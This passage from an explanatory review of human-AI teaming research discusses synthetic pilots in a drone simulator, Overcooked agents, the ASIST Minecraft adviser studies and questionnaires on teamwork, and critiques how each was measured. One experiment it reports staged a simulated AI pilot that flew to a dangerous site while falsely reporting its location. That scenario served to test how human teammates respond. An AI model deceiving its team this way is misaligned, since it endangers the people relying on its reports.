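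Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a score that reflects both the order and the timing. If $I$, $N$ and $F$ are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback for one target, the score is

$$\kappa = \frac{F - I}{F - N}.$$

Suppose the information arrives in minute 1, the pilot and photographer negotiate in minute 3, and the feedback follows in minute 4. The score is then 3. If the negotiation had come in minute 1 and the information in minute 3, the score would be one third. A score above 1 means that the information came before the negotiation. A higher score isn't necessarily better, since a team can follow the right order with many different timings.

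### Pushing and pulling information

Team members push information when they offer it unasked, as when a pilot announces "I am at 2500 feet now," and pull it when they request it, as when a photographer asks for the altitude. Pulling takes at least two messages and works only if someone notices that information is missing. Pushing requires a member to know what teammates will need, so researchers treat it as a sign that the team has learned to anticipate those needs.

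The researchers also calculate two outcome scores. The mission score starts at 1,000, and the team loses points for missed targets, for time spent with a warning or alarm showing and, most heavily, for a low rate of good photographs. Target processing efficiency is calculated for each target and also starts at 1,000. The team loses one point for every second it spends within range of the target, and 200 points if the photograph is bad or missing. This score depends more directly on coordination, because a team that has settled everything in advance can photograph the target almost as soon as it comes within range.

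### From a chat log to a percentage

To see whether a team falls into a routine, the researchers used recurrence analysis, which looks for moments when a system returns to an earlier state. They divided each mission into 40 one-minute windows and recorded a 1 for each member who sent a message in that minute and a 0 for each who didn't. A six-minute stretch might look like this:

| | Minute 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
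|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minute 4 matches minute 1 for all three members, minute 5 matches minute 2, and minute 6 matches minute 3. These matches can be plotted on a grid with the minutes along both axes and a point wherever two different minutes match. The points (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6) form a diagonal line. Such a line means that the team repeated a sequence, rather than just one minute, which would appear as an isolated point.

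Determinism is the share of these points that lie on diagonal lines:

$$\text{determinism} = \frac{\text{points on diagonal lines}}{\text{all recurrence points}}.$$

If a grid has 20 points and 12 of them lie on diagonal lines, determinism is 12/20, or 60 per cent. Researchers count only one half of the grid because it is symmetrical. A higher value means that the team repeats sequences of messages more often, so its pattern of messages is more predictable.

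A team can be predictable without being well coordinated, because silent minutes match one another too. If nobody writes anything for five minutes, those minutes produce ten matching pairs, nine of which lie on diagonal lines, so a team that has stopped communicating scores as 90 per cent deterministic.

The measure also depends on how often people write. If each of the three members writes in half of the minutes, at random, any two minutes match for all three members with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$. If two neighbouring points are enough to make a line, expected determinism is about $1 - (1 - 0.125)^2$, or 23 per cent. If each member writes in 80 per cent of the minutes, still at random, expected determinism rises to about 53 per cent. Two teams with no routine can therefore differ by 30 percentage points only because one writes more often. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the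 minutes in each team's log and recalculating determinism.

The log also omits the content of messages and their order within a minute. With about a dozen targets in 40 minutes, a team has three or four minutes for each. The log may show the same row of ones whether the navigator informs the pilot just before the negotiation or just after it.

### When people think the pilot is a machine

In the first experiment, 20 teams of three flew five missions each. Every pilot was an ordinary participant, but in half the teams the navigator and photographer believed that the pilot was a computer program. This was a Wizard of Oz study, but the pilots didn't know that their teammates took them for a program.

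Cooke and colleagues found almost no difference in the mission score, which averaged 256 for teams that thought their pilot was a machine and about 259 for the others. The number of messages and the rated quality of the teamwork didn't differ significantly either. People who believed the pilot was a machine liked their pilot more and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions (696 in total, against 511), but the average difference between the two groups of teams could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

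The 2019 summary adds that these teams planned less and processed targets less efficiently. It concludes that merely believing the pilot wasn't human made it harder for people to anticipate what their teammates needed.

It isn't clear how many of the navigators and photographers believed that their pilot wasn't human. When asked afterwards whether they had suspected at any time that the pilot was human, 90 per cent said yes. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the question was leading, and some people probably guessed the truth only when they read it. According to the 2016 report, the navigator and photographer in the comparison teams were told only that their human pilot was somewhere else, but according to the 2019 summary, all three signed their consent forms together. If they did meet, the two kinds of team differed in more than what they believed about the pilot, since people may plan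 more readily with someone they have seen.

The 2019 summary reports determinism of 77.6 per cent for one example team with a supposed machine and 46 per cent for one with an acknowledged human. When Cooke and colleagues analysed all 20 teams in 2016, using the sequence of who wrote to whom, they found no significant difference in determinism (p = 0.230). The later analysis used the minute-by-minute log and did find more stable communication in the teams with a supposed machine. Because the difference depends on how the chat is coded, it is weak evidence about how the teams worked.

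### A novice, an expert and a cognitive model

In the second experiment, the pilot was a real program built on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and decisions with explicit rules. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could hold a simple conversation about the mission. It handled language much less flexibly than a 2026 language model. An ambiguous message could confuse it or even make it malfunction, so its teammates had a template to follow when writing to it.

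Ten teams flew with this program, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with an expert human pilot. The expert was an experimenter who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right times. The table shows the averages that Cooke and colleagues report.

| Measure | ACT-R pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
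| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The ACT-R teams' mission scores were 44 points higher than the novice teams', but the difference could be chance (p = 0.178). The ACT-R teams also processed targets significantly less efficiently. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that the program could work as a full team member but that the teamwork needed to improve.

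Even the match in mission scores may overstate the program's performance. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, although they were writing to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. That makes sense for studying how people coordinate with a working agent, but the failures matter to anyone deciding whether to use the agent as a pilot.

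In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the program's individual score averaged 889, higher than the novice pilots' 765 in the experiment. With human teammates, the program's score fell to 608. The drop resembles that of Overcooked agents trained by self-play, although this program was not trained that way.

#### What the teams said to each other

Members of the ACT-R teams gave the fewest status updates. Cooke and colleagues describe these teams as pulling more information than they pushed, but judging by the counts, they seem to have done less of both. Their inquiries about one another's status stayed between five and six, while those in the novice teams fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. People in the teams with human pilots probably asked less because they had learned what to send one another without waiting for a question.

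The expert's teams did best on nearly everything. Their odds of dealing with an unexpected event introduced by the experimenters, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice teams. The ACT-R and novice teams did not differ significantly on this measure, which the researchers use as an indicator of team situation awareness (the ability to notice a change and respond to it together). According to the 2019 summary, one of the most important findings is that one member, here the pilot, can change how everyone else communicates. The expert's results fit this well, but to confirm it, researchers would need to count only the messages from the other two members, because an expert who sends many updates directly raises the team's total.

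#### A rule that may have held back the human teams

The program couldn't combine information about a target from several messages, so the researchers told the navigators in all three conditions to put it all in one message. This kept the comparison fair in one sense, but it also made the human teams communicate in a way that suited the program.

In *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021) compared these teams with earlier ones that had no such rule. A navigator in the simulator might write "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", meaning a speed of 200 to 500 knots, an altitude of 1,000 to 2,000 feet and a radius of five nautical miles. Teams without the rule settled on their own order, spread the details over several messages and left out limits that didn't apply. Teams with the rule varied the order unusually little and mentioned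 limits that didn't apply more often.

An earlier group of text-chat teams performed better than some of the teams with the rule, and Bibyk and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the earlier teams were free to develop a routine. If so, the novice teams were a weaker benchmark than ordinary human teams would have been, and matching them was less of an achievement. But the groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences could also explain the gap.

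### Failures and a cyber-attack

In the third experiment, 20 teams (22 in a later account of the procedure) flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The pilot was a trained experimenter who imitated the ACT-R program, including its limited vocabulary. This let the researchers decide exactly when the "program" would fail.

The teams faced three kinds of disruption. In an automation failure, part of the pilot's or photographer's display went blank for five to seven minutes, and their teammates had to supply the missing information. In an autonomy failure, the pilot kept asking for information it already had, flew on before the photographer was ready, or misread an instruction. The cyber-attack came in the last ten minutes of the final mission, when the pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and claimed to be somewhere else.

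Mission scores, target processing and teamwork ratings improved over the ten missions. Members also sent more information without being asked and requested less. They got better at overcoming automation failures but worse at overcoming autonomy failures, and they dealt poorly with the cyber-attack.

The schedule of failures may explain why teams became less successful at overcoming autonomy failures. In each of the last three missions, the autonomy failure was a misread instruction, whereas earlier missions had a mixture. If misread instructions were harder to notice or fix, success would have fallen even if the teams were getting better at handling each kind of failure. The results therefore don't establish that people learn to work around a broken screen but not around an AI teammate's mistakes. The experiment also had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether people would have caught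 a confused human pilot any sooner.

### Whether moderate stability is best

*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) analyses the 30 teams from the second experiment. It describes the ACT-R teams as rigid, the novice teams as unstable and the expert's teams as "metastable", meaning that they had a routine but could depart from it. Because the expert's teams performed best, the paper concludes that moderate stability combined with flexibility is best for teams in general.

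This idea has limited evidence behind it, but it is plausible. A team with no routine has to work everything out again for each target, while a team that can't leave its routine will struggle when a screen goes blank.

The expert pilot's teams had moderate stability, but a skilled pilot who asks good questions would raise the score regardless of the rhythm of the messages. With the best pilot in the middle condition, a curve through all 30 teams would peak in the middle even if stability had no effect. A more convincing test would compare teams within one condition, for example to see whether moderately stable novice teams beat both rigid and unstable ones, but ten teams per condition are too few for that.

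The percentages in the 2019 summary don't help much either, because each describes one example team.

| Experiment | Example team | Determinism | How the researchers describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pilot supposedly a machine | 77.6% | More predictable |
| First | Pilot known to be human | 46% | Less predictable |
| Second | ACT-R pilot | 52% | Rigid |
| Second | Novice pilot | 34% | Unstable |
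| Second | Expert pilot | 47% | Metastable |
| Third | High performer | 48% | More rigid |
| Third | Low performer | 54% | Less rigid |

Lower determinism should mean less rigid communication, but the text on the third experiment describes the team with 48 per cent determinism as more rigid than the team with 54 per cent. The word "rigid" is probably a slip, because the successful team had the lower determinism, which fits the text's conclusion that more flexible teams overcame more failures. Even so, a difference of six percentage points between two teams would be hard to interpret.

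The description of what those two teams did is more useful. Members of the successful team wrote more during every failure, including the cyber-attack. In the other team, the navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and the photographer either didn't notice the attack or failed to anticipate what the others needed. In the second experiment, too, the ACT-R example team's high determinism came partly from stretches when all three members were silent. The rigidity the researchers describe may often be just a lack of communication, which counting messages would detect.

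The claim is also hard to disprove unless the range of values that counts as moderate is defined in advance. Researchers could set that range before collecting data. Better still, they could give teams equally skilled pilots and randomly assign some pilots to follow a strict message routine and others to vary it.

#### Timing the response to a failure

Instead of looking for an ideal level of stability, researchers can measure how quickly a team changes its behaviour when something goes wrong. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, did this with data from the third experiment and a later one. Their software recorded the state of 39 components every second, including who was writing to whom, which controls people were using and whether the aircraft was speeding up. Within a moving two-minute window, they calculated the entropy of the combined states,

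$$-\sum_n p_n \log_2 p_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the window that the system spends in state $n$. A system that stays in one state has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among four states has an entropy of 2. After each failure, the researchers timed how long entropy took to rise to an unusual level, to reach its most extreme value and to settle down again.

Entropy was higher during failures than during routine flying in both experiments. The response times were consistently related to target processing efficiency and less consistently to the mission score. This approach has the advantage of connecting the measurement to a known event and including what people do as well as when they write. But the third experiment alone produced 192 correlations, of which nine or ten would look significant by chance, so Grimm and colleagues concentrate on the medium and large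 correlations. The repeated pattern in the second data set is better evidence than any single correlation.

### When an agent acts too fast

A partner's speed can matter as much as its actions. Before the program was added to the simulator, Cooke and colleagues compared ten teams that talked over an intercom with ten that used text chat. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The intercom teams scored higher in every mission, but the overall difference could be due to chance. Across all the teams, shorter delays went with higher scores.

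Computer agents usually create the opposite problem, because they can act many times while a person is still deciding. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this in Overcooked with an agent trained by self-play. In one study, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In the other, the agent kept the same policy (its rule for choosing actions) but waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human players.

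The researchers recruited 436 people through Mechanical Turk. After exclusions, the data covered 62 pairs of people, 91 people paired with the fast agent, and 85 paired with the slowed agent. Each person played all 20 rounds with the same partner.

| | Agent at machine speed | Agent at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team compared with two people | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.04) |
| Mixed team compared with two agents | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.03) |
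| Mixed team's score divided by that of the better unmixed team | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Who did what | The person did more of everything | The agent handled more of the onions, the person more of the plating and delivery |

A ratio above 1 would mean that the mixed team beat both unmixed ones, which didn't happen at either speed. The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 doesn't by itself show that mixed teams improved, because slowing the agent also slowed the pairs of agents in the comparison. Suppose mixed teams delivered six soups in both studies and human pairs delivered eight. If two agents delivered 46 soups at machine speed and eight at human speed, the ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.75 with no improvement in the mixed teams. These soup counts are invented, because Roessling and colleagues don't report the actual deliveries. The second study found weaker evidence that mixed teams did worse than human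 pairs, which suggests that the mixed teams did improve but doesn't show by how much.

The division of work is better evidence. With the slowed agent, the two partners took on more distinct roles and shared the work more evenly, and the difference between the studies was fairly large (0.73 standard deviations). Surprisingly, the faster agent did less of the work, probably because it had trained only with partners as fast as itself. A person who presses a few keys a second pauses often by comparison, and the agent had probably never learned how to respond to those pauses.

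Roessling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result shows that an agent trained at one speed may work badly with people who play at another, but not that fast agents are always worse partners. Training a fast agent with partners of many speeds would help settle whether they are.

The exclusions also complicate the comparison with human pairs. About 45 per cent of the people recruited for those pairs were excluded from the analysis, compared with 10 per cent of those paired with the fast agent and 22 per cent of those paired with the slowed one. A human pair was lost if either member quit or did nothing useful, so the remaining pairs may have been unusually diligent. That could partly explain why the mixed teams did worse, particularly in the second study, where the evidence for a difference was already borderline.

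### A changing team with a level score

A team can reorganise its work without changing its results, as in the Overcooked study that McDonald and Gonzalez ran to demonstrate CoGrid. Over 20 rounds with one fixed agent, the 23 participants made a growing share of the deliveries while the team's score stayed level.

Because the agent's policy was fixed, the change must have started with the people. They may have discovered that the agent was good at filling the pot and left that job to it, which would be a sensible division of labour. They may also have preferred delivering because that step visibly scores, or because they earned a three-cent bonus per dish. The delivery counts fit all of these explanations, and the study, which McDonald and Gonzalez present as a proof of concept, had too few participants to distinguish between them.

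They also suspect that the agent's skill hid what people learned. Their second game, a simple volleyball simulation, shows how much a strong partner can affect a shared measure. Rallies between a person and an agent lasted longer than rallies between two people, mainly because the agent reliably returned the ball. Judging the human players by rally length would have overrated those who played with the agent.

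Researchers could test for learning by giving each person a new human partner after the last round. If people who had spent 20 rounds with the agent then did better than beginners, they had learned something that the team's score didn't measure. If they did no better, the growing share of deliveries probably came from a habit that suited only that agent.

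## Measuring shared understanding and perceived teamwork

A team can coordinate badly because its members understand the situation differently. If a drone pilot thinks the camera needs an altitude of 2,000 feet and the photographer expects 3,000, the team will miss the picture even if each does their own job well. Researchers call a team's collective thinking "team cognition", and they disagree about where to look for it.

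### Common knowledge or joint activity

On one account, team cognition is in the minds of the individual members. A mental model is organised knowledge of how something works, which a person uses to explain what is happening and predict what comes next. Members who share a mental model can predict what the others will do. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) notes that their models needn't be identical. For example, the pilot has to know which altitude suits the camera, but not how to focus it.

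The other account, interactive team cognition, comes from Nancy Cooke and others who studied teams in the drone simulator. They argue that team cognition consists of members asking, warning and correcting one another, and that it exists only while they do so. Three people who know quite different things can therefore succeed by each speaking up at the right moment, where three people with identical knowledge fail because nobody mentions a storm.

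The two accounts lead researchers to measure different things.

| Account | Measure | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Similarity of answers or concept maps | Asks each member the same questions, or has each draw lines between related ideas | Members can agree and be wrong, and different roles need different knowledge |
| Common knowledge | Questions during a paused task | Freezes the task, hides the screens and asks what is happening and what will happen next | The pause interrupts the teamwork, and the questions hint at what to watch |
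| Joint activity | Response to a planned disruption | Changes something without warning and records who notices, who tells whom and whether the team copes | One skilled member may rescue everyone, and a session has room for only a few disruptions |

Suppose a pilot and a photographer each draw a concept map, with lines linking ideas such as altitude, speed and focus. If the pilot draws six lines, the photographer draws five, and four are the same, the two maps contain seven different lines and their similarity is 4/7, or 57 per cent. This figure doesn't show whether the four shared lines are correct, or whether the other three matter to both jobs.

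Researchers can pause a task, question team members about it and check their answers against the facts, but the team's average score doesn't show who answered incorrectly. If two of three members know the altitude, the team scores 67 per cent whether the member who doesn't know is the photographer, who needs it at that moment, or the navigator, who may not.

A planned disruption, such as the blank displays in the drone simulator, tests team situation awareness more directly, because the team has to notice the change and respond. But if the team fails, the researcher can't tell whether nobody knew what was wrong or somebody knew and kept quiet. Asking each member afterwards would help to distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to use both kinds of measure. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) also combine the accounts in *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, treating communication and coordination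 as the process of team cognition and a shared mental model as its product.

### What an AI's mental model could be

Researchers who use a questionnaire to measure mental models assume that a respondent's answers and actions draw on the same knowledge. This is roughly true of people but may not be of an AI agent, and the phrase "the AI's mental model" means something different for each kind of agent.

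For a scripted agent, a mental model could mean the rules plus whatever the program has stored about the current mission. Researchers could read every rule of the pilot program in the drone simulator. If none of them concerns what the photographer needs, the program has no model of those needs, even if it behaves sensibly.

A trained policy, such as an agent that plays Overcooked, is a network that turns observations into moves, so it can't answer questions about which way its partner will walk. Researchers can look for information about the partner in the network's internal activity, but finding it doesn't prove that it affects the agent's moves. They can also put the agent in the same situation with different partners and see whether its moves change.

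A language model will answer any questionnaire, which makes it easy to misjudge. Its answers are generated text, and the plan it describes may not be the plan it follows. What it knows about a teammate may also exist only in the current conversation, so a questionnaire given in a fresh session would in effect test a different partner. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) describes simulated rescue teams made up of language models. It also describes a survey, adapted from research on people, about how each member views its own performance and the team's. Such a survey can show whether the models give human-sounding answers, but not whether they understood one another.

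Prediction is a fairer test for all of these agents. The researcher asks the agent to predict a teammate's actions or identify the teammate's beliefs, then checks the answer. Beliefs are harder to check because the researcher has to know what the teammate really believes. Researchers in a large American programme solved this problem by planting the beliefs.

### False beliefs in Minecraft

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) was a four-year programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It aimed to build AI advisers that could infer what team members know and want, and help them work together. Arizona State University and the company Aptima ran the experiments in Minecraft, a video game in which players move around a world made of blocks. Other universities and companies built the AI.

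| Study | Participants | Task | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 people playing alone | Three 10-minute rescue missions | Infer what the player had learned |
| 2 | 64 teams of three | Two 15-minute rescue missions | Infer beliefs and predict actions, without giving advice |
| 3 | 111 teams of three, in one later count | Two 17-minute rescue missions | Advise the team; some teams had a human adviser or none |
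| 4 | 276 people in changing teams of three | 1,160 bomb-disposal games | Advise the team |

Huang et al. (2023) describe the first study, in which every player carried a device that beeped once outside a room with only low-risk victims and twice if the room held a high-risk victim. The researchers explained the beeps to a third of the players, told another third only that high-risk victims were worth more points, and told the rest neither of these things. AI agents and three human observers then had to infer from how each person played which training that person had received.

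The second study used teams of three. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers gave team members different and partly conflicting information. Members could work as a medic, who treats victims, a searcher, who finds and moves them, or an engineer, who clears rubble. Each had a map showing victims and rubble in a section of the building that the others' maps left blank. Regular victims were worth 10 points and critically injured ones 50, but all three members had to gather around a critically injured victim to wake them before the medic could begin treatment.

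The conflict came from numbered blocks that players could leave as signs for one another. For two members, a 1 meant "no victim here" and a 2 meant "regular victim here". The third member's instructions reversed these meanings. If Red finds an empty room and leaves a 1 outside, Blue, who has the reversed instructions, thinks there is a victim inside and goes in. An observer who considers only what is in the room would expect Blue to walk past. To predict Blue's move, the observer must also consider Blue's false belief.

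This is a version of the Sally-Anne test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say Sally will look in the basket.

Six AI agents and a few human observers took the test on 24 missions kept out of the agents' training data. They predicted the team's final score, inferred which map and which block meanings each player had, and predicted whether a player would enter a marked room. The agents nearly always did better than guessing, but the human observers were more accurate than every agent on all four tasks. The agents were furthest behind on the two tasks that involved false beliefs.

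The human observers may have beaten the agents because they had better evidence. They watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents worked from the game's log of events. The test was also easier than real life because there were only three possible maps and two possible sets of meanings. In a real misunderstanding, the adviser doesn't have a list of what the other person might have got wrong. The agents also date from 2021, so the result is weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

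### Advisers that chose when to speak

In Study 3, the AI began giving advice. Six research groups each built an adviser that monitored the game and sent text messages to one, two or all three players. The medic could diagnose injuries, the engineer knew which parts of the building might collapse, and the fastest member could detect victims from outside a room.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, explain how the adviser from the University of Southern California (USC) chose its messages:

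1. Other programs turned surveys and game events into measures of teamwork, such as how much effort the team was making and which requests for help had gone unanswered.
2. The adviser used these measures to update its estimates of how well the team was coordinating, keeping up its motivation and watching out for its members.
3. It calculated how much each message available at that moment would be likely to improve teamwork, and used the result to decide whether to send one.

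The adviser had no model of the building or the victims. Its designers set the strength of each link in its calculations by hand, using what they call "significant guesswork".

One of the adviser's messages pointed out that a player wasn't responding to a teammate. The adviser could send it once the teammate had made at least two requests and the player had met none of them. It was sent in 18 missions, and unresponsiveness fell afterwards in 12. Another message suggested that someone help a player with at least five unmet requests. It was followed by an improvement in only two of 20 missions.

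The 12 out of 18 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the adviser spoke when a player was being unusually unresponsive, and such spells often end without help. A better test would use a coin flip to decide whether the adviser sends each available message.

The six advisers sent very different messages. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,067 messages over 232 missions. Some were specific, such as advice to ask Green to remove out-of-date markers. But *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) reports that 30 per cent of all messages were encouragement. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

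Teams that received a larger share of encouragement tended to score lower in their second mission (a correlation of −0.24), while those that received a larger share of useful information tended to score higher (0.32). The advisers reacted to what teams did, so struggling teams may have attracted more encouragement, though 38 identical messages of encouragement may also have been a nuisance. Similarly, among teams with the USC adviser, those that received a larger share of reminders about marking rooms placed fewer markers. The reminders may have put people off, but it seems at least as likely that the adviser reminded the teams that weren't placing any.

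### Whether the advisers raised scores

No published result clearly shows that ASIST's AI advisers helped teams score higher than teams with a human adviser or no adviser. Study 3 included all three kinds of team, so it could have provided this comparison, but the published analyses mostly concern other questions.

Pynadath and colleagues report that teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with none. This surprising result suggests that the game left little room for an adviser to help, or that useful advice is hard to give while people are busy. The 13 teams with the USC adviser had the lowest scores but the best ratings for collective effort. They had done worse on tests of gaming skill before the missions, so the adviser may not have caused their low scores.

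Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, later tried to explain why teams without an adviser seemed to do so well. They used software to sort transcripts of 222 missions into eight groups by the words players used, then ranked the groups by average score. Sixteen of the 28 missions without an adviser (57 per cent) fell into the top three groups, compared with 72 of the 168 with an AI adviser (43 per cent). The researchers conclude that stronger teams happened to end up without an adviser.

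Their data can't establish this. The transcripts come from the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages, so a team might talk like a weak team because it is weak or because its adviser is distracting it. Only a measure taken before the missions, such as the gaming tests, could separate these explanations. With about 14 teams for each adviser and 14 with none, the gap could also easily be due to chance.

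In the same analysis, teams with each of the AI advisers switched between the eight ways of talking in a different pattern from teams without one, while a human adviser made no detectable difference. At most, this shows that the AI advisers changed the conversation, whether or not they improved it.

The *TRIBE* method is still interesting as a measure of joint activity, since its eight groups account for 18.5 per cent of the variation in scores. From the first tenth of a transcript, the software correctly predicted the whole transcript's group 47 per cent of the time, while always choosing the largest group would have been right 16 per cent of the time. But a team that finds many victims will talk more about moving them, so the talk may be as much a result of a good score as a cause of it.

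#### The 1,160 games

Study 4 replaced the rescue task with bomb disposal. Some bombs needed red, green and blue tools in a set order, and nobody could carry more than two colours, so players had to plan who would bring which tools. They had ten minutes in the field but could return to a shop, where the clock stopped, to talk for as long as they liked. Two AI advisers sent messages with advice about teamwork, and players chose their replies from a list.

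*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* reports no clear benefit over what one might expect from human-only teams, but it makes this comparison only in passing and treats performance as outside its scope. A fair test would randomly give some teams the adviser and others none, as in *Socratic* (2025), where only the experimental group received prompts from an AI coach. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, Adam Fouse of Aptima says the AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

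The 1,160 games from this study are public, and ASU News calls them the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. They include observations every few hundred milliseconds, which anyone can use to study how teams plan or respond to advice. Of the 276 players, 233 were male, and the average age was 20. One person took part in 131 games, so an analysis that treats each game as an independent team would greatly understate the uncertainty in the results.

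### Higher scores with less sense of a team

*Who/What Is My Teammate?* provides the clearest case of performance and perceived teamwork moving in opposite directions. McNeese and colleagues used a simulation in which a team manages emergency response. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, the simulation was NeoCITIES, and each team had three people, two people and an AI, one person and two AIs, or three AIs.

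| Team | Team score and situation awareness | Perceived team cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | Lowest | Highest |
| People and AI | Higher than teams of people | 58% below teams of people |
| Only AI | Highest | – |

People in the all-human teams felt that they understood one another best, but their teams performed worst. Perceived team cognition did not predict performance.

The AI-only teams did best, so the agents were evidently good at this task. Replacing a person with a better player can raise a team's score even if the teamwork gets worse, so these results don't show that shared understanding is unimportant. The mixed teams also did worse than the AI-only teams, so they showed no synergy by the whole-team comparison used for tasks that need several members. To find out whether shared understanding helped, researchers would have to compare teams with equally skilled members.

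The ratings are also hard to interpret. The agents of 2021 were poor at conversation, and people may have reported little shared understanding because they couldn't find out what the agents were doing. The percentage difference between ratings depends on where the scale starts, so a rating 58 per cent lower doesn't mean 58 per cent less understanding. On a scale that starts at 1, a drop from 5 to 2.1 is a fall of 58 per cent. If the same scale were renumbered to start at 0, the drop would be from 4 to 1.1, a fall of 73 per cent.

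In ASIST's bomb-disposal games, teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork more highly, so ratings of teamwork may partly reflect how the game went. The teams' ratings of the AI adviser didn't depend on the score, perhaps because they didn't consider the adviser part of the team.

### Two scales for perceived teamwork

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents two questionnaires for people working with an AI partner, with matching versions for people working with a human partner. Respondents rate each item from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

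People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate their partner in a single joint task. The scale draws on eight qualities of a good partner from joint activity theory, such as making its intentions obvious, being reliable, taking direction and knowing its limits. The researchers turned each quality into everyday statements that begin "I had the feeling that", for example that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". They began with 15 items and kept 14.

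The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt part of a team. It has nine items, three each about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution. It covers both contributions because it draws on theories of cooperation in which each side gives something up to help the other.

Three studies with 409 people tested the scales:

- 94 students played the card game Hanabi with another person, an agent that followed rules based on human play, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning.
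- 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One version did only what the user wanted, one also offered sources, one simplified the text against the user's aims, and one failed at the job.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner on the cooperativity scale only, because the researchers thought that route-planning software had too little agency to be a teammate.

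The Hanabi players' average ratings show what the scales can detect.

| Partner | Cooperativity | Team as a whole | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Scores on the scales differ clearly between the two agents, which fits the earlier finding that Hanabi players preferred a rule-based partner. The gap between the person and the rule-based agent is small, and it may come from players knowing who their partner was when they gave their ratings. The researchers told them only after the games, before they filled in the questionnaires.

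People rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with, probably because many think of themselves as cooperative. Answers to the three items on one's own contribution were also only weakly consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, averaged 0.55 for these items, compared with 0.93 for the cooperativity scale. The researchers advise caution with the three items and think they need more work.

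A high alpha shows that the items are consistent with one another, but they may still not measure cooperation. Ratings of the partner's cooperativity correlated closely with ratings of its competence (0.74 on average). The agent trained by reinforcement learning had learned Hanabi by playing with the rule-based agent, so it may have struggled with unfamiliar partners, as self-play agents do. Players may therefore have marked it down for playing badly rather than for cooperating badly. Comparing a skilled agent that hides its intentions with a clumsy one that makes them clear would help separate perceived cooperativity from perceived competence.

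#### What a feeling of teamwork can show

The ratings are good evidence of what working with an agent is like. They can show that an agent was unpleasant to work with despite a good score, and the separate items may help a designer see what to fix, for instance if people find the agent talkative but hard to direct. Because the items are worded the same way for human and AI partners, researchers can also compare the two directly.

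Questionnaires about perceived teamwork don't show whether the partners understood each other. Only one partner fills them in, and that person may not know about a misunderstanding. In the ASIST rescue missions, Red and Blue could misunderstand each other and still finish a game convinced that they agreed perfectly, as long as Blue never acted on one of Red's markers.

The item that the researchers dropped from the cooperativity scale comes closest to this problem. It was about whether the partner could recognise that the two of them approached the goal differently. Hanabi players were less confident in answering it than in answering any other item on the scale, and their answers fitted poorly with the rest. That is understandable, since they would have had to know what their partner thought they were thinking.

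The researchers say the next step is to compare the ratings with task performance, errors and how often people follow or override the AI. This would show whether the feeling of teamwork predicts anything useful. Testing understanding directly requires a question with a known answer. A researcher could ask both Red and Blue what a 1 means or, if Blue is an AI, put a 1 outside an empty room and see whether Blue goes in.

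## How far results carry beyond one experiment

A measurement applies first to the people, agent and task that produced it. Whether it applies to other teams depends partly on how similar they are to the original one, and Hughes and Habli found that studies of "human-AI teams" cover very different arrangements.

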